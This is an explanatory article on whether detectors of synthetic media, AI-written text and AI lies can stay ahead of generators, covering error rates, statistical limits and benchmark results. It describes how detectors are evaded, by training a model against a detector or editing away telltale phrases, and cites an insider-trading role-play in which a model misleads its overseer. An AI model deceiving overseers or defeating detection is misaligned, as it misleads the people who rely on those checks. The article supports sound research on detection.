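# Whether Detectors of Deceptive or Synthetic AI Output Can Stay Ahead of Generators

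## What it means for a detector to stay ahead

A generator is an AI system that produces text, images, video or speech on request. Chatbots write essays, image models turn a sentence into a photorealistic image, and voice-cloning tools imitate a speaker from a recording. A detector tries to tell a generator's output from genuine material or, in newer work, an AI model's lies from its honest answers. Most detectors are programs that return a score, though a forensic analyst or a teacher checking an essay does much the same job.

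People tend to be bad at detecting AI output unaided. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study in which participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes and mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time, and another in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. The generators in both studies are already old. The report also lists detection tools that "cannot keep pace with generation quality" among the problems facing policymakers. Whether that is right depends on what a detector is meant to detect, how we count its errors, and what we mean by keeping pace.

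### Three things to detect

The most familiar target is synthetic media, meaning images, video and audio that AI has made or changed. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency, uses a definition that covers content "significantly altered or generated by algorithms". The word "significantly" is open to interpretation. If someone removes a passer-by from a holiday photograph and AI fills the gap, most of the picture is still real. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, argues that the label "synthetic" alone becomes less informative as generation becomes an ordinary editing step. A real performance can carry synthetic speech, and a wholly generated advertisement can be authorised and honestly labelled. Viewers need to know which operation changed the part of the item they are relying on.

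The problem is worse for AI-written text because people can easily mix their own words with a machine's. One writer asks a chatbot to fix the grammar, another takes its outline and writes every sentence, and a third rebuilds a machine's draft paragraph by paragraph. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) uses cases like these to show that "AI-written" has no single boundary. The article is itself such a case, since GPT-5.6 Pro generated portions of the early drafts and Schnell rewrote most of the sections. A detector must reduce that history to a yes or a no using only the final text. Even a correct yes would not prove that a student broke the rules, since the rules may allow some kinds of help.

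Deceptive statements by an AI model are a different target, because the source of the words is already known. The detector has to establish whether a chatbot's answer contradicts what the model internally represents as true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a definition borrowed from philosophy, in which an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) similarly targets the "knowing falsehood" and excludes statements that are true but misleading. Under both definitions, a mistake that the model represents as true is not a lie. Many of these detectors are probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, so they can use evidence that a finished photograph or essay doesn't contain.

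Deception detectors are hard to evaluate because their test cases are hard to label. Researchers who generate an image know it is synthetic, but they can't be certain what a language model "believes", especially when a user has told it to play a part. Von Klinski's group counts a falsehood told in the role of a flat-earther as a lie, because it contradicts the model's consistent answers as an ordinary assistant and because the user receives the same wrong content either way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is more doubtful about such cases. In one widely used role-play test, a model receives an insider tip, may trade on it against company policy, and then misleads its overseer. Unless researchers agree on whether this is deception, they can't agree on a detector's error rate.

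### Looking for traces and checking marks

Passive detection means examining an item without assuming that anyone has marked it. It relies on traces the generator left by accident, such as shadows that don't match the lighting, odd intonation, an unusual distribution of fine detail across an image, or wording that is slightly too predictable.

Authentication means checking for a deliberately added mark, such as a watermark or a provenance signature. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the generator works into its output. A provenance signature is a record of a file's origin and edits that a camera or program attaches and signs with a cryptographic key, so that later tampering breaks the signature. (NIST reserves "content authentication" for showing that an item is genuine, but the check is the same whether the mark identifies a camera or an image model.) Content with a valid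 signature can still be false. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Microsoft, points out that the signature shows who signed the file, so people can trust the content only as far as they trust the signer.

A passive detector fails when the traces it relies on change, which can happen whenever a company releases a new generator. Authentication fails when the generator's maker declines to take part, or when the content loses its mark, as happens to signed records when someone takes a screenshot. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a benchmark of deepfake image detectors, concludes that passive detection is the only option for unmarked material already in circulation.

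### Scores, thresholds and errors

Detectors usually return a score, and the user has to choose the threshold above which to treat content as AI-generated. In *FAKE Video Of Giant Sea Worm* (2026), the fact-checking site Lead Stories ran a clip of a huge worm rising behind a cruise ship through two commercial detectors. Hive Moderation rated it 99.9% likely to contain AI-generated content, and Sightengine rated it 78% likely. A website that removed everything scoring above 80% would have removed the clip if it used Hive Moderation but kept it if it used Sightengine. A score is also not necessarily a probability. Schnell notes that a figure such as 98% may be a rescaled model output, a rank within some reference collection, or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made. Lead Stories sensibly looked beyond the scores, noting that the creature resembled a sandworm from the film *Dune*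 and that no established news outlet had reported the incident.

Once the user fixes a threshold, two numbers describe the detector's behaviour. The true positive rate is the share of fakes it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either one is close to meaningless without the other. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can also mislead, because a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate on a collection in which 1% of items are fake.

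To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Detectors with the same AUROC can nevertheless catch very different shares of fakes when few false alarms are acceptable. Suppose detector A ranks 80% of fakes above every genuine item and scatters the other 20% at random among the genuine ones. Detector B ranks 80% of genuine items below every fake and scatters the other 20% at random among the fakes. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. At thresholds where each detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine items, A catches about 80% of the fakes, while B catches 5%. Careful evaluations therefore also include the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate.

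### Why most flags can be wrong

How far a user can trust a flag depends on the detector's two error rates and on the base rate, the share of checked items that are fake.

Imagine a platform that checks a million images, of which 1% are fake. Its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Of the 10,000 fakes it flags 9,500. Of the 990,000 genuine images it flags 49,500. That makes 59,000 flags, and only about 16% of them are right. In general:

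share of flags that are right = (true positive rate × base rate) ÷ (true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Schnell works through the same arithmetic for student essays. With the detector unchanged, the result swings enormously with the mix of items:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% | 500 |
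| 5% | 47,500 | 47,500 | 50% | 2,500 |
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% | 25,000 |

The bottom row may be realistic. Hany Farid, who specialises in deepfakes, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. The base rate will be different for homework handed in to a teacher or identity photographs sent to a bank, and often nobody knows what it is.

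When 1% of images are fake, catching every fake would raise the share of correct flags only from 16% to 17%. For 95% of flags to be correct, the platform would need to cut its false positive rate a hundredfold, to about 0.05%, or one genuine image in 2,000. With the same error rates, as fakes become more common, each flag is more likely to be correct, even though more fakes slip through.

### Counterfeiters and police

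The comparison with forged money has been part of this field since 2014, when Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs). According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, they likened one neural network to a team of counterfeiters and a second to the police. In his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow gave the police two duties, to allow legitimate money and to catch counterfeit money, which correspond to the two error rates above.

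The networks train each other in a loop. The generator turns random numbers into images. The second network, the discriminator, receives both real and generated images and estimates how likely each is to be real. It then adjusts its internal settings to tell the two apart better. The generator adjusts too, with a large advantage, because the training procedure uses the discriminator to calculate how each small change to the generator would alter those estimates. In the mathematical ideal, the loop ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator gives every image a 50% chance of being real. Developers then keep the generator and no longer need the discriminator.

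Taken literally, the analogy implies that the police lose. But real counterfeiters don't get a detailed correction from the police after every attempt, and makers of deployed detectors can try to keep such feedback from attackers. Young and colleagues recommend that detection services limit each customer's queries and withhold confidence scores, which help attackers approximate the detector. Withholding scores doesn't protect detectors that anyone can download. NIST notes that someone who has a language model's weights, the numbers that define it, can train the model against a chosen detector until the detector does little better than chance, or worse.

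A more important difference is that a central bank designs the genuine note and gives it security features that are easy to check and hard to copy. A GAN's discriminator can only inspect the images it receives and cannot control what real ones look like. The police in the 2014 analogy are doing passive detection, whereas a shopkeeper who tilts a banknote to look for a hologram is doing something much closer to authentication.

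### Four meanings of staying ahead

People who say detectors are winning or losing may mean any of four things, and a detector can succeed at one while failing at another.

The simplest meaning of staying ahead is *current accuracy*, where the detector makes few errors on the generators in use today. Young's group speculates that Microsoft's own image and video detectors might reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody has manipulated the item to fool them. That estimate depends heavily on both conditions. The group also describes a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining failures do more damage.

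*Recovery* concerns how a detector performs after a new generator is released. Detectors often work well only on particular generators, and their performance may drop on an unseen generator, one whose output was not in their training data. The size of the drop matters, as does the time developers take to repair it. One detector might fall behind for a week after each release and another for a year, even if both score the same on an old benchmark.

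Central banks tend to judge their success by the *scarcity of successful fakes*, meaning how many counterfeits are in circulation for every million genuine notes. By this standard a defence can do well with poor detectors, or with none. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, found no documented case in which a deepfake video decisively changed a result in the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users, rather than detection software, exposed most of the fakes that did appear. Scarcity is the hardest of the four standards to measure for AI, because victims of fraud often keep quiet and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, there is hardly any systematic data on prevalence. Some fakes, such as AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, do harm without fooling anyone,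 so a detector that labelled them all correctly would not undo the abuse. According to Raza, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counted 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

In the most demanding sense, staying ahead means having a *lasting advantage*, one that would survive a perfect generator. Such a generator's output would follow exactly the same distribution as genuine items, so the total variation distance between the two distributions, a measure of how far apart they are, would be zero. No passive detector could then do better than chance. A signature could still work, because someone who imitated a news agency's photograph perfectly would still lack the agency's secret key.

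## The statistical limit on telling generated content from real

When the total variation distance between real and generated content is zero, a passive detector can only guess. For any larger distance, the error rate of the best possible detector can be calculated. In practice, it also matters whether the distance is shrinking, which depends on what generators actually do. People often cite the calculation as if it answered that question too.

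### Total variation distance and the smallest possible error

Human writing and a particular language model's output each have a probability distribution over all possible texts. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each text.

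A world with only four possible texts is enough to see how it works:

| Text | Probability from a person | Probability from the model | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 10% | 30% | 10% |

The differences are 20, 0, 0 and 20 percentage points, so TV is 0.2. Text D alone accounts for the gap, since the model produces it 30% of the time and people 10%.

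To find the smallest possible error, Schnell assumes that the detector has the exact probabilities for both lotteries and that half the texts come from each. The detector then makes the fewest errors by naming whichever source is more likely to produce a given text. It is wrong only when the less likely source produced the text, so each possible text adds half of its smaller probability to the error rate. In the example, the smaller probabilities add up to 80%, so the detector is wrong 40% of the time.

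The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the difference between them. Adding this up over all texts gives 1 − TV, and therefore:

smallest possible average error = (1 − TV) ÷ 2

More computing power can't get a detector below this error rate, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to do better. An error of zero requires a total variation distance of 1, which means that no text could come from both sources. Ordinary prose doesn't meet that condition, since either a person or a model could write "Thank you for your email."

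### The ceiling on AUROC

The same reasoning limits the two error rates at every threshold. The false positive rate and the share of fakes missed must add up to at least 1 − TV, so the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this to derive the best-known limit in the field:

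AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The right-hand side is the area under a curve that takes the highest permitted true positive rate at every false positive rate. Some values:

| TV | Smallest average error | Highest possible AUROC | Most fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 5.5% | 0.994 | 90% |

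With a TV of 0.5, a detector could have a respectable AUROC and still miss half the fakes at a tolerable false-alarm rate. In the bottom row, an example from Sadasivan and colleagues, a plagiarism checker must catch 90% of machine-written essays while wrongly flagging only 1% of human ones, which is possible only if the two distributions barely overlap.

The formula gives a ceiling on AUROC. For any human distribution, Sadasivan and colleagues can construct a machine distribution for which the best detector reaches that ceiling, but for most pairs of distributions it falls short. In the four-text world, where TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.65, below the ceiling of 0.68. The theorem holds for any two distributions, including distributions of images or voices, but it doesn't give the TV between any real generator and any real population.

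### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the pessimistic reading assumes a detector that sees one short sample. Someone who wants to know whether a bot runs a social media account can read hundreds of its posts. If every post comes from the same source, the weak evidence in each one adds up.

Suppose a phrase appears in 50% of human sentences and 60% of a model's. It is nearly useless for classifying a single sentence. A detector that flags every sentence containing the phrase catches 60% of the model's sentences but wrongly flags 50% of the human ones, for an AUROC of 0.55.

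In passages of 100 independent sentences, the phrase appears about 50 times if the writer is human and about 60 times if it is a machine, with a standard deviation of about 5 in each case. If we pick one passage of each kind, the machine count is higher by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 7. The machine passage therefore has the higher count about 92% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.92. With 400 sentences, the AUROC is 0.998. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the detector catches 38% of machine passages with 100 sentences and 95% with 400.

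The general proof by Chakraborty and colleagues uses the same counting argument. If the TV for one sample is δ, then by definition there is some set of texts that the machine produces more often than people do, by a margin of δ. The detector counts how many of its n samples fall in that set and puts its threshold halfway between the counts expected for the machine and for people. The chance that the count falls on the wrong side of the threshold shrinks exponentially with n × δ², so a number of samples proportional to 1/δ² is enough to reach any AUROC below 1.

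If the model improves until it uses the phrase in only 55% of sentences, the detector needs about 400 sentences to do what it previously did with 100. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), a survey that presents the two results together, describes the required number as growing exponentially with the overlap. However, its formula is an inverse square, which means detectors need far fewer sentences than exponential growth would require.

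The two results are compatible. The AUROC ceiling still applies to 100 sentences, but TV is now measured between whole collections of 100, and it approaches 1 as the collection grows. The survey also notes that how much text a single source supplies depends on the application. A moderator may have an account's entire history, while a teacher often has one essay.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. They made machine versions by prompting language models with the opening words. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores follow bell curves, a second independent passage should raise 0.73 to only about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably helped. Still, more text clearly makes detection easier, since several ready-made detectors also improved as the passages got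 longer.

### Dependent sentences and mixed sources

Sentences in one document aren't independent, because they share a topic, an author and often a prompt. Suppose the 100 sentences fall into ten groups of ten, and within each group either every sentence contains the telltale phrase or none does. The detector then has ten observations instead of 100, and its AUROC drops from 0.92 to about 0.67.

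Chakraborty and colleagues cover dependence in a second theorem, which requires more samples as the groups get larger and more tightly linked. They conclude that detection remains possible for any δ above zero, but their proof works only when the dependence is weak compared with δ, and some ordinary kinds of dependence are stronger than that.

Suppose, for example, that writers use a certain phrase in 50% of their sentences on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between writers, and that the model's rate varies just as much around 60%, depending on the prompt. With a very long essay, the detector can measure exactly how often the author uses the phrase, but it still can't determine whether an author with a rate of 60% is a person or a machine. The AUROC for this feature stays at about 0.67 however long the essay gets.

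Mixed authorship also weakens the evidence. If a person wrote half of the 100 sentences, the phrase appears in about 55% of them and the AUROC falls to 0.76. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives a general theorem for long texts in which a share α is human-like. The exponent that governs how fast errors shrink is multiplied by (1 − α)², so a half-human text must be four times as long to give the same evidence.

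Mixing in ordinary human sentences only weakens the signal, but a careful editor can remove it. If the editor replaces one machine sentence in six with a sentence that lacks the phrase, the rate drops from 60% to five-sixths of 60%, or 50%, which matches the human rate. A detector that relies on this feature alone then can't tell the text from human writing, however much of it there is to test.

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, found the exact share of edited words at which detection becomes impossible in a simplified model of language. In their model, each word depends on a fixed number of preceding words, human writers differ, and an editor has a probability ε of replacing each word with any word they like. The boundary depends on the largest ratio, over all words, of the machine's probability of choosing a word to that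 of the human writer it most resembles. For the telltale phrase that ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, which puts the boundary at 1 − 1/1.2, or one-sixth. If the editor changes at least that share of words, the two error rates of every detector add up to at least 1, however long the text is. If the editor changes less, there is a test whose error rates both approach zero as the text gets longer.

That test requires knowledge of ε and of the whole range of human writers, which nobody has. Li and colleagues draw a more practical method from it, limiting how strongly any single word can count as evidence of a human author so that a few odd substitutions can't outweigh the rest of the evidence. In a controlled experiment that replaced 20% of machine text with human text, this limit improved the average detection rate of all seven detectors they tried.

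### A proof and an experiment with images

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that if a generator's images follow exactly the same distribution as real ones, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common class. Suppose 70% of a collection is genuine. Before a detector examines an image, the chance that it is genuine is 70%. By Bayes' rule, examining the image leaves that chance unchanged, because a real camera and the generator were equally likely to produce it. The best policy is therefore to call every image genuine, which is right 70% of the time.

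Their experiments used generators that are far from perfect. They took 19 image datasets, including handwritten digits, medical scans and food photographs, and trained a separate diffusion model on each. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. For each dataset, they then trained six detectors on equal numbers of real and generated images. The smallest detector was a network with about 40,000 adjustable parameters. The largest was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million parameters. It had already been trained on a large collection of photographs, and they fine-tuned it by training the whole network further on this task.

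As a measure of complexity they used the size of each dataset after compression divided by its original size. Repetitive images compress well and score low. A selection of the results, at 32 × 32 pixels, where guessing would give 50%:

| Dataset | Complexity | Average accuracy of six detectors | Smallest detector, reading pixels | Fine-tuned ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.163 | 81.7% | 80.3% | 96.0% |
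| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.395 | 76.3% | 72.6% | 94.8% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.537 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST) | 0.538 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.701 | 89.1% | 57.7% | 99.9% |
| Food photographs (Food101) | 0.747 | 84.8% | 57.7% | 99.9% |

On average, fakes were easiest to detect at intermediate complexity. Aczel and colleagues explain that a generator learns simple images almost perfectly, while the natural variety in more complex collections hides its mistakes. The last column complicates the second half of that explanation, because the fakes among the food photographs contained mistakes that the smallest detector missed. That detector did little better than guessing, while the fine-tuned ResNet was almost never wrong about the same images.

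The fine-tuned ResNet scored at least 99% on 14 of the 19 datasets. Its worst result was 93.8%, on handwritten Japanese characters. With equal numbers of real and fake images, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, so if a detector reaches accuracy a, TV must be at least 2a − 1. TV was therefore at least 0.87 even for the Japanese characters, which means these generators were far from the limit in the proof.

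Higher resolution also helped the detectors. Aczel and colleagues raised the size of images in one dataset of abdominal scans from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 pixels, and all six detectors were very accurate at the largest size. The larger images contained more fine detail, and the generator got more of it wrong. Shrinking or compressing a picture can destroy this evidence and can never add any, which matters for anyone checking images online.

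The conditions favoured the detectors, because each was trained on output from the generator it had to catch. The generators were also small and, unlike commercial systems, none made images from written prompts. Aczel and colleagues still think detectors will probably lose "eventually". That forecast depends on generators continuing to approach the distribution of real images, and a study of one generator design at one moment can't show that they will.

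### When every writer is different

So far "human writing" has mostly meant one known distribution. Schnell objects that no such distribution exists, since a schoolchild taking an exam and a novelist revising a draft write differently. There is no single machine distribution either, because a model's output changes with its version, settings and prompt.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies this to a university that has one essay from a student and doesn't know how that student normally writes. Each student's writing has its own distribution, and the detector must avoid falsely accusing any of them. Garland derives three limits from the rule that the rates at which a detector flags text from two sources can differ by at most the total variation distance (TV) between those sources.

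Suppose that 10% of students write essays whose distribution is within a total variation (TV) distance of 0.05 of the AI's output, and that a detector catches 80% of AI essays. The detector must then wrongly flag at least 75% of those students' honest essays. Even if it never flags anyone else's honest essays, its false positive rate across all students is at least 7.5%, or at least 750 false accusations per 10,000 honest essays.

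The second limit applies if the university wants to protect every student from false accusations. If no student may face a false positive rate above 1%, and the student whose writing is closest to the AI's has a total variation distance of 0.05 from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

The third limit applies to groups of students, such as everyone writing in a second language, rather than to individuals. A group's average false positive rate is at least the detector's true positive rate minus the total variation distance between the group's pooled writing and the AI's. Garland suggests that this explains the high false accusation rates researchers have measured among second-language writers.

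Pooling different people's writing can hide a difference that would be obvious in one person's work. Suppose one student always writes in a plain style, another always writes in an ornate style, and an AI picks one of the two styles at random. A detector that doesn't know which student submitted an essay can do no better than chance, because the students' pooled writing matches the AI's exactly. A teacher who knows the plain writer's earlier work would catch that student using the AI half the time, when it picked the ornate style, and would never make a false accusation.

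Chakraborty and colleagues argued that human diversity helps detectors, because the full variety of human writing is hard for a model to reproduce. That is true of the whole distribution of human writing, but a student who hands in one machine-written essay only needs it to look like the work of some plausible student.

Garland stresses that the numbers in these examples are illustrative. A TV of 0.05 over a whole essay is a strong assumption, because it means even someone who knew the student's habits perfectly would be wrong 47.5% of the time. Small differences also add up within an essay. If each of 50 independent sentences had a TV of 0.1, the TV for the essay would be about 0.5.

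Garland defends the figure partly by treating published estimates of the distance between human and AI writing as an upper limit for these students. But pooling generally reduces the distance, because, as Garland notes in the paper's appendix, the pooled distance is no larger than the average of the individual distances. So the inequalities are sound, but nobody knows how many students they affect. Garland sensibly recommends that universities run a detector on essays they know were written without AI and count the false positives in each group.

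These limits apply to a single finished text. A university can get around them by gathering other evidence, such as drafts or earlier essays. Schnell suggests questioning the student, because an examiner can base each question on the last answer, making it easier to tell whether the student or an AI wrote the essay. The questions would test whether the student understands the essay, which may be what the university wanted to know anyway.

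### Whether generators are heading for the limit

Ganie (2025) makes a strong form of the impossibility argument in *Uncertainty in Authorship*. Training a language model to give high probability to human text reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so as training drives the divergence to zero, TV also goes to zero and the best detector's error rises to 50%. Ganie also proposes, by analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, that certainty about authorship trades off against the naturalness of the text, but does not derive this relation.

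Each mathematical step about TV is correct. The weak point is the claim that training takes models to the limit, or close enough to matter. The KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token (a word or piece of a word). To guarantee a TV of 0.1 or less, that sum must not exceed 0.02. For a 500-token text, that is an average of 0.00004 per token. A model could improve greatly by its developers' usual measures and still be far above that figure, and a longer text would require an even lower average.

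There is little direct evidence of convergence. Sadasivan and colleagues say they assume that better models have a smaller TV, and they tested this in two ways. In an artificial language with three-token sequences, where they could calculate TV exactly, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They also compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with web text like its training data, and the estimated TV fell as the models grew. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and kept only the sequence of groups. This discards most of the information a detector could use, so the full TV may be much larger and may not fall at the same rate.

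*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) reports that output from diffusion models is closer to real data than output from the older GANs, by 39.5% for images and 18.6% for video. These figures compare summary features that a fixed neural network extracts, so they are useful for judging realism but are weak evidence about TV. If a generator copied real photographs perfectly except that it made every pixel value even, people would see no difference and the features would barely change, but a one-line program could pick out almost every fake.

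Most developers also don't want their models to write like a random sample of humanity. People use chatbots to get prose that is clearer or more correct than their own, and Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a model that succeeds at this has a detectably different distribution from human writers. Developers may also try to remove prejudices that are common in human text. Some add watermarks, which deliberately make the model's distribution differ from that of human text.

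Someone who wants to deceive tries to make the total variation distance (TV) between generated and human text small. Sadasivan and colleagues note that an adversary can train a model to imitate a particular group of people, a much narrower target than human writing in general. The deceiver may not need a small TV, because the detectors in use can fall as far short of the best possible detector as the smallest network did on the food photographs. Human writing is changing too. Schnell observes that writers adapt to AI tools, and if they pick up a chatbot's habits, the distance could shrink even if the generator doesn't improve.

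## Detecting text written by AI

Nobody knows the exact distributions of human and machine writing, so detectors rely on indirect evidence. Some measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples, and these now do much better.

### Scoring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and usually picking one of the more likely ones. A detector can run a similar model over a finished text to get the probability of each token in it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprise. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.7, and one with 1% has a surprise of 4.6. The average surprise over the whole text is its log-perplexity, which tends to be lower for machine writing than for human writing.

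Perplexity can mislead, because an odd prompt produces an odd text. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are unsurprising given the prompt, but without it, and a detector doesn't have it, the passage had a higher perplexity than the average human text.

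The detector Binoculars corrects for this with two closely related language models. It first calculates the text's log-perplexity under one model. Then, at each position, it takes the other model's predictions for the next token and calculates how surprising they would be, on average, under the first model. This second figure, the cross-perplexity, estimates how surprising machine-written text would be in the same context.

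Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text ÷ log cross-perplexity

The capybara passage scored 0.73, so it was 73% as surprising as the baseline. Binoculars treats anything below 0.901 as machine-written, so it classified the passage correctly.

*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) uses a similar comparison. It samples alternative tokens from a language model at each position and checks how much more probable the real text is than the alternatives. *Glimpse* (2024), which extends the method, explains that machines tend to choose words the model gives a high probability, while people don't necessarily do so.

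Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT don't need examples from the generator they are meant to catch, and both did very well in their developers' tests. Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and Fast-DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.989. Later results are much worse. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) lists three later AUROC measurements for Fast-DetectGPT of 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46, the last of which is worse than guessing. In the paper's own comparison, on 5,000 texts from many public datasets, Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.86 and Binoculars 0.62. Creo and Ranganath were presenting a rival detector, which ranked first in that comparison. They suggest harder test sets, better generators and selective reporting as possible reasons for the decline, but their comparison can't separate the effects of these.

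### Learning from matched pairs

To train a classifier, developers collect texts they know people wrote and have language models write texts of the same kind. If the human examples were restaurant reviews and the machine examples were essays, the classifier would learn to recognise essays rather than AI writing.

The developers of Pangram, a commercial detector, train it on human texts paired with "mirrors", AI texts that closely match them, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). They also use hard-negative mining, in which they run the classifier on more human writing, add the texts it wrongly flags to the training data, and train it again. This lowers the false positive rate where it was highest. For long documents, Pangram scores the text in segments and combines the scores.

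The drawback is that the classifier's internal settings don't translate into reasons a person could give for its verdict. Creo and Ranganath give the example of a professor who accuses a student based on a "95% AI" verdict, then can't explain it at the hearing.

### Results on full-length texts

Detector developers advertise near-perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, and that its competitor GPTZero claims 99.76% accuracy with a 0.08% false positive rate. Outside tests support these claims to a surprising degree, at least for texts of several hundred words that a model wrote in full from an ordinary prompt.

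Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from Amazon reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of nearly 1,000. They also tested them on counterparts to every passage written by each of four language models. With the best threshold for each genre, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of any model's texts. GPTZero wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%. An open classifier trained on GPT-2 output wrongly flagged 31% to 78%.

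Choosing thresholds on the same passages used for the test makes every detector look more accurate than it is. But Pangram also did well at a fixed threshold of 0.5, where it wrongly flagged none of the human passages and missed 1% to 3% of the AI ones. Jabarian and Imas recommend that institutions first decide what false positive rate they can tolerate and then compare how much each detector misses. With false positives capped at 0.5%, only Pangram still caught nearly all the AI passages.

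Three tests from 2026 used newer generators. In June, the research group Epoch AI took 495 passages of about 500 words each by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote passages on matching topics, some from a plain prompt and some imitating a particular author.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) took abstracts from the journal PNAS and had 23 versions of language models reduce each one to its key points, then expand those into a new abstract. They counted a rewrite as missed only if the detector Pangram labelled it fully human.

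The largest and latest test, from November, is *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). It covers 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, and it also uses general-purpose chatbots as detectors, giving each one only the text and fixed instructions. One of its authors works at Pangram.

| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
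|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, plain prompts | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| Epoch AI, imitating an author | Pangram 3.3.2 | same texts | 30 of 297 |
| | GPTZero | same texts | 32 of 297 |
| | Originality.ai | same texts | 53 of 297 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewritten abstracts | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the generator |
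| Desai and colleagues, fully AI texts | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 3% |

Across the three tests, Pangram wrongly flagged one of about 15,000 human texts. The true false-positive rate could still be about 0.6% after no errors in 495 texts, or about 0.03% after none in 9,687, assuming that future texts resemble those tested.

Miss rates vary far more. The same version of Pangram caught all of Epoch's plainly prompted texts but missed four in five abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. The rewrites were probably harder to detect because they kept a human author's points, and because abstracts are short and follow strict conventions. Epoch also found scientific writing the hardest genre, with Pangram missing 25% of the imitations of scientific writing but only 1% of the imitations of fiction. Genre can't be the whole explanation,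 though, because Pangram missed only 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites of the same abstracts.

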